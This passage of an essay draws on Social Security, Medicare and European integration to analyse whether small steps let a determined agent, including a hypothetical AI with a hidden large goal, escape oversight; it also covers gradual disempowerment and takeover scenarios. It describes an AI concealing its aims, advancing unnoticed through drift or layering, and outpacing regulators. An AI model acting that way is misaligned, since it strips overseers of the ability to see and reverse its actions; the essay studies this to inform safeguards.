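The comparison assumes that all the monthly changes go in the same direction, which is rarely true of a legislature. If 60 per cent of them go forward and 40 per cent go back, the first government ends up only 24 units from where it started. An AI that kept one goal would not reverse its own steps, though people might still reverse them.

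Lindblom added that a reformer can use small changes to reach ends that people would have resisted if the reformer had revealed them. Anyone worried about an AI with a large goal will read this as a warning that the AI could do the same.

### The people who built Social Security

The Social Security Act of 1935 covered only about 55 per cent of American workers. Over the next four decades its administrators helped add more occupations, then disability insurance, then hospital care for the old. Derthick (1979), in *Policymaking for Social Security*, describes how a small group of specialists dominated these decisions. She thought the public accepted the results too easily, partly because the subject was technical and "the forward steps each seemed so small".

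Some increases in Social Security benefits were large. According to Hoover Institution figures, benefits more than doubled between 1950 and 1954 and rose by another 83 per cent between 1965 and 1972. Most of the earlier increase came from a single 77 per cent rise in 1950, which largely made up for a decade of inflation.

Wilbur Cohen, one of the programme's leading officials, had a much larger aim. In *Reflections on the enactment of Medicare and Medicaid*, he writes that he had wanted health insurance for everyone since 1940. After President Truman's plan for it failed, Cohen drew up a sequence of smaller measures in 1950. The government would start by paying doctors and hospitals to treat people on public assistance, then protect and later insure disabled workers, and after that cover the elderly. Congress had enacted versions of all these measures by 1965, when it created Medicare for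 people over 65 and Medicaid for the poor.

Cohen said he wanted officials to learn by doing, because nobody had experience of running health insurance on that scale. His colleague Robert Ball, then commissioner of Social Security, gave a more political reason. *Background on Medicare's founding and ease of expanding Medicare to all Americans* (Hartmann, 2010) quotes a 1995 article in which Ball wrote that they had favoured insurance for the elderly solely because it had the best political chance. He added that "we expected Medicare to be a first step toward universal national health insurance", although the public record contained some explicit denials. Both reasons could be true. But a small step taken to learn looks the same from outside as one taken to prepare for a larger one, and the same would be true of an AI's steps.

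The programme's main opponents did not believe the denials. In 1956 the American Medical Association (AMA) told Congress that paying for poor people's medical care was "only a forerunner" to medical benefits under old-age insurance. The AMA was right, but Congress passed Medicare anyway nine years later. Wilbur Mills, who chaired the committee in charge of the bill, expected his colleagues to ask whether Medicare was an "entering wedge" for compulsory insurance for all. Cohen suggested that Mills could answer them by expanding the bill to cover the main groups of poor people as well, and Medicaid grew out of that conversation.

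Much of this was improvisation. Medicare's coverage of doctors' bills, for example, came from a Republican proposal that Mills unexpectedly asked Cohen to combine with the hospital plan, and officials drafted it almost overnight. Cohen described his 1950 strategy after it had succeeded, and people looking back on a success tend to remember having planned more of it than they did.

The reformers never reached their final aim. Tropman recalls in *Medicare and Pediacare* that Cohen also wanted insurance for children under five, with the age limit rising by a year each year while Medicare's came down. If Medicare's limit had fallen by a year each year, the two would have met at age 35 after 30 years, and everyone would have had insurance. Congress refused to start with the children, and Americans still generally have to be 65 or disabled to get Medicare.

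The officials also resisted a larger step when somebody else proposed it. In 1953 the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, wanted everyone over 65 to become eligible for Social Security pensions at once. According to the economist Paul Romer, who retells the episode from Derthick's book in *Martha Derthick and Policymaking for Social Security*, the programme's executives quietly passed criticisms of the plan to the unions, who passed them to the press. The executives feared that paying people who had never contributed would turn an insurance programme into welfare and destroy its support. The plan failed, and five years later 35 per cent of people over 65 were still ineligible, many of them very poor. The executives' patience protected their long-term goal but harmed people who were old at the time.

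### Monnet's method in Europe

Jean Monnet, a French planning official, also had a very large goal, but he and his allies announced it. On 9 May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, read out a proposal, drafted by Monnet and his staff, to put French and German coal and steel under a common authority. The declaration called this "a first step in the federation of Europe", in the text that the Robert Schuman Foundation quotes. It also said that Europe would not be made "all at once, or according to a single plan", a line the European Union quotes on its page *Schuman declaration May 1950*.

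Monnet planned the direction and the first step, and left most of the later steps to be decided as events unfolded. He expected cooperation in one industry to create problems that governments could solve only by cooperating in another. For instance, a common market in steel works badly if railways charge more to carry foreign steel, so the governments soon had to deal with freight rates too. Political scientists call this spillover. Six countries formed the coal and steel community in 1951 and a general common market in 1957, and twelve had adopted a common currency by the time its notes and coins appeared in 2002.

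Governments and voters also stopped the process several times. The French parliament blocked a joint European army in 1954. In 1965 President de Gaulle kept French ministers away from the community's main meetings for about seven months, in a dispute partly about majority voting. French and Dutch voters rejected a European constitution in 2005. Moravcsik (2008) suggested that Europe might have reached a stable settlement, within which further changes would be small. Europe has still not become a federation.

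The policy scholar Giandomenico Majone calls Monnet's approach integration by stealth. A foreign minister had announced the goal to journalists, but each measure had its own economic justification, and voters seldom had a chance to accept or reject the combined result. In a lecture at the London School of Economics, Majone (2007) granted that the traditional methods had been reasonably successful between 1945 and 1975 but argued that they now needed radical reform.

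These two histories show that small steps can take a determined group a very long way. They can't show how often this happens, because historians seldom write about reformers who took small steps and got nowhere. Cohen's and Monnet's groups also needed other people's votes to the end, and both failed to win the last ones.

### Changes that nobody votes on

Social Security and the European treaties at least grew through public decisions. Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen's *Beyond Continuity* (2005) and James Mahoney and Thelen's *Explaining Institutional Change* (2010) classify ways an institution can be transformed while most of its original rules stay in place. The table applies three of these ways to an office that issues permits for power lines.

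| Kind of change | What happens | In the permit office |
|---|---|---|
| Layering | People add new rules beside the old ones, and the new ones grow | An optional fast track run by an AI starts with small repairs and ends up handling most applications |
| Drift | The rule stays the same while conditions change, so its effect changes | An official must still sign every permit, but applications rise from 20 a week to 2,000 |
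| Conversion | People use an existing rule for a new purpose | Officials use an emergency power meant for storm damage to approve ordinary lines |

In the example of drift, an official who works 40 hours a week starts with two hours for each permit and ends with 72 seconds. Nobody weakened the safeguard or proposed to, so there was never a bill to oppose.

Mahoney and Thelen relate the kind of institutional change to how easily defenders of the old rules can veto a new one and how much discretion people have in applying the rules. Layering is likely where vetoes are strong and people have little discretion. Where discretion is wide, strong vetoes favour drift and weak vetoes favour conversion.

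This complicates the idea that the need for consent protects people from an AI. Seventy clearances are as formidable an obstacle to a new law that would make human signatures mean something again as to one that would abolish them. Mahoney and Thelen also describe "subversives", who want to replace an institution but follow its rules and hide how much they want to change. An AI could do the same without breaking any rule that an auditor might check.

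### Why small steps might still be reassuring

Small steps give people time to notice what an AI is doing, object to it and undo it, much as they let a ministry correct its own errors. They also bring the AI into contact with many people, any of whom might notice something odd. Suppose each step has a 2 per cent chance of leading somebody to work out the AI's aim and stop it. If the chances are independent, the AI has a 9 per cent chance of getting through 120 steps. It would have much better odds with one large step that had a 50 per cent chance of discovery.

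The chances are unlikely to be independent. If every watcher checks each step for immediate harm, and no step causes any, then an AI that gets through the first 20 steps will probably get through the other 100. People may also check less carefully after a long run of good results. The AMA's experience in 1965 shows that people can see where a series of steps leads and still fail to stop it.

There is another reason for reassurance. An agent that can't predict the results of large untried actions can't count on seizing control in a single move, and a failed attempt would expose it. This protection is real, but it may not last. Popper allowed that a large plan could work if enough small trials came first. An AI that spent nine years learning how a country's ministries, courts and power companies respond to small changes might know enough in the tenth to risk a large one. The protection is also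 weaker against sabotage, because wrecking a power grid takes much less knowledge than building one.

### Losing influence without a takeover

The discussion so far concerns a single AI with a plan, but Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could permanently lose control of their societies even if no AI was trying to take it.

They start from why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, but they also have influence because the systems can't run without them. Pay for work has made up about 60 per cent of the American economy for over a century, so firms have had customers with money. Governments have needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI does most of this work more cheaply, people lose the influence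 that comes from being needed, and their deliberate influence weakens. Each firm or ministry would have a good reason to replace people, because it would fall behind if its rivals did so first.

Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less. Norway is a counterexample, since it was a settled democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But it still needs its people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, so it doesn't test the extreme case of a state that needs none of these from them.

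People might not mind for a long time. Suppose their incomes grow by 3 per cent a year while the whole economy, driven by AI, grows by 10 per cent. After 25 years their incomes have doubled, but their share of the economy has fallen from 60 per cent to about 12. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them.

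Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI profits and sharing them out would only move the problem, because citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. They also doubt that noticing the trend would stop it, because companies that had grown rich by replacing people would use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and anyone who held back from replacing people would lose ground to those who did not.

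The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such scenarios leave out how societies behave when people feel threatened. In the scenarios, every feedback loop makes matters worse and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas people in real societies organise, strike, vote and fight. People also act on what they expect, as when customers who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and make it fail. The expectation of very powerful AI could therefore set off a large conflict long before the technology arrived, and the trend might branch or reverse.

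This is a good objection to treating gradual disempowerment as the default, but it is less reassuring, since such a conflict could itself go badly and Jedlička does not show that the people who resisted would win. Kulveit and colleagues also consider opposition. They claim it would weaken as people's labour mattered less. Workers would have little leverage in a strike, for example, if nobody needed their labour.

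Resistance also requires people to feel that they are losing something. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that they may not feel cultural losses, because culture shapes the preferences by which people judge it. If AI gradually changed what people wanted, they would experience the change as their own. This is possible, but it would mean that people's contentment is no evidence that all is well, and it is hard to say what would be. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation in a speculative account set around 2049, in which governments keep attending to emergencies, so slow losses never become their top priority.

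### Must the safeguards be perfect?

A forum post, *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, goes further and argues that "muddling through" is not safe without perfect safeguards. It grants that AI improves smoothly, that the first very capable systems are fairly kind, that experiments on weaker systems are informative, and that defences keep pace with attacks. Even so, its author expects, with a lot of uncertainty, that most ordinary humans will die or die out within about 10 to 80 years.

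The argument relies on selection. Developers or the AIs themselves can copy and modify digital minds, so there will be many varieties. At least one will try to gather resources as fast as it can, and without a single authority to stop it, it will outgrow the rest. To use invented numbers, if 1 per cent of AIs increase their resources by 20 per cent a year and the others by 10 per cent, the fast growers own half of everything after about 53 years. They don't have to hate people to eventually want the land and energy that people are using.

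One reader replied that somebody who saw the first practical steam engines in 1712 could not have planned a path from there to a good future, because they could not have foreseen electricity, nuclear weapons or the internet. A drastic attempt to control what followed, he argued, would probably have made things worse. He also feared that any authority strong enough to provide perfect safeguards would be an inescapable tyranny. He supported muddling through because he saw no alternative, though he did not think it was likely to end well.

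The post's author conceded in response that people could plausibly muddle through to lasting safeguards, and that the author had no plan that did not look like muddling through in some sense. The remaining claim is that people have to reach good safeguards before the AIs that care about them lose their lead.

"Perfect" also seems too strong for the earlier years. If an imperfect rule cut the fast growers' rate from 20 to 15 per cent, they would need about 103 years instead of 53 to own half of everything. Partial safeguards can therefore give people time to improve them. They would not be enough if a single failure let one variety escape all restraint, because safety would then be one of Schulman's policies with a threshold.

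### Visible, reversible and slow enough

Whether small steps are reassuring depends mostly on whether the institutions around the AI let people see the steps and where they lead. The AMA recognised a forerunner of national health insurance in 1956 because Truman had publicly proposed the whole programme a few years earlier, and Schuman said publicly in 1950 that he wanted a European federation. An AI's goal may not be on record anywhere, and its developers may not know it. People would then have to infer the direction from the steps, which they could do only if someone was tracking how the steps combined.

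People also have to be able to reverse the steps. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as losing meaningful influence and permanently lacking any realistic way to restore it. A legal right to reverse a step may not give people a realistic way to do so. Congress could have repealed Medicare at any time, but by 1985 Cohen knew of no substantial group that wanted it to, because so many people had come to rely on it. Britain did leave the European Union after 47 years, but leaving took more than three and a half years from the referendum, and Britain still had a working state of its own to go back to. If a permit office lets an AI replace a tenth of its staff each year, it can easily undo any one of the first few cuts, but after the last one nobody is left to train new recruits.

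Speed matters as well, and Lindblom's formula needs only one more term to show how:

change before anyone responds = size of step × steps per month × months needed to respond

If an AI takes a step of one unit each month and its regulator needs six months to react, the AI gets 6 units ahead. If it takes a step of 0.1 units every day and the regulator needs 18 months, it gets about 55 units ahead. That is further than the single large reform of 50 units, which would have needed a vote.

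A legislature could respond by limiting the total change instead of each step. It might let an AI raise or lower electricity tariffs by no more than 5 per cent between annual reviews, however many changes it made. A similar limit on the share of permits that go through the fast track would deal fairly well with layering. Such limits would not help with drift, because the rule about signatures never changes. Somebody would have to notice that the official now has 72 seconds.
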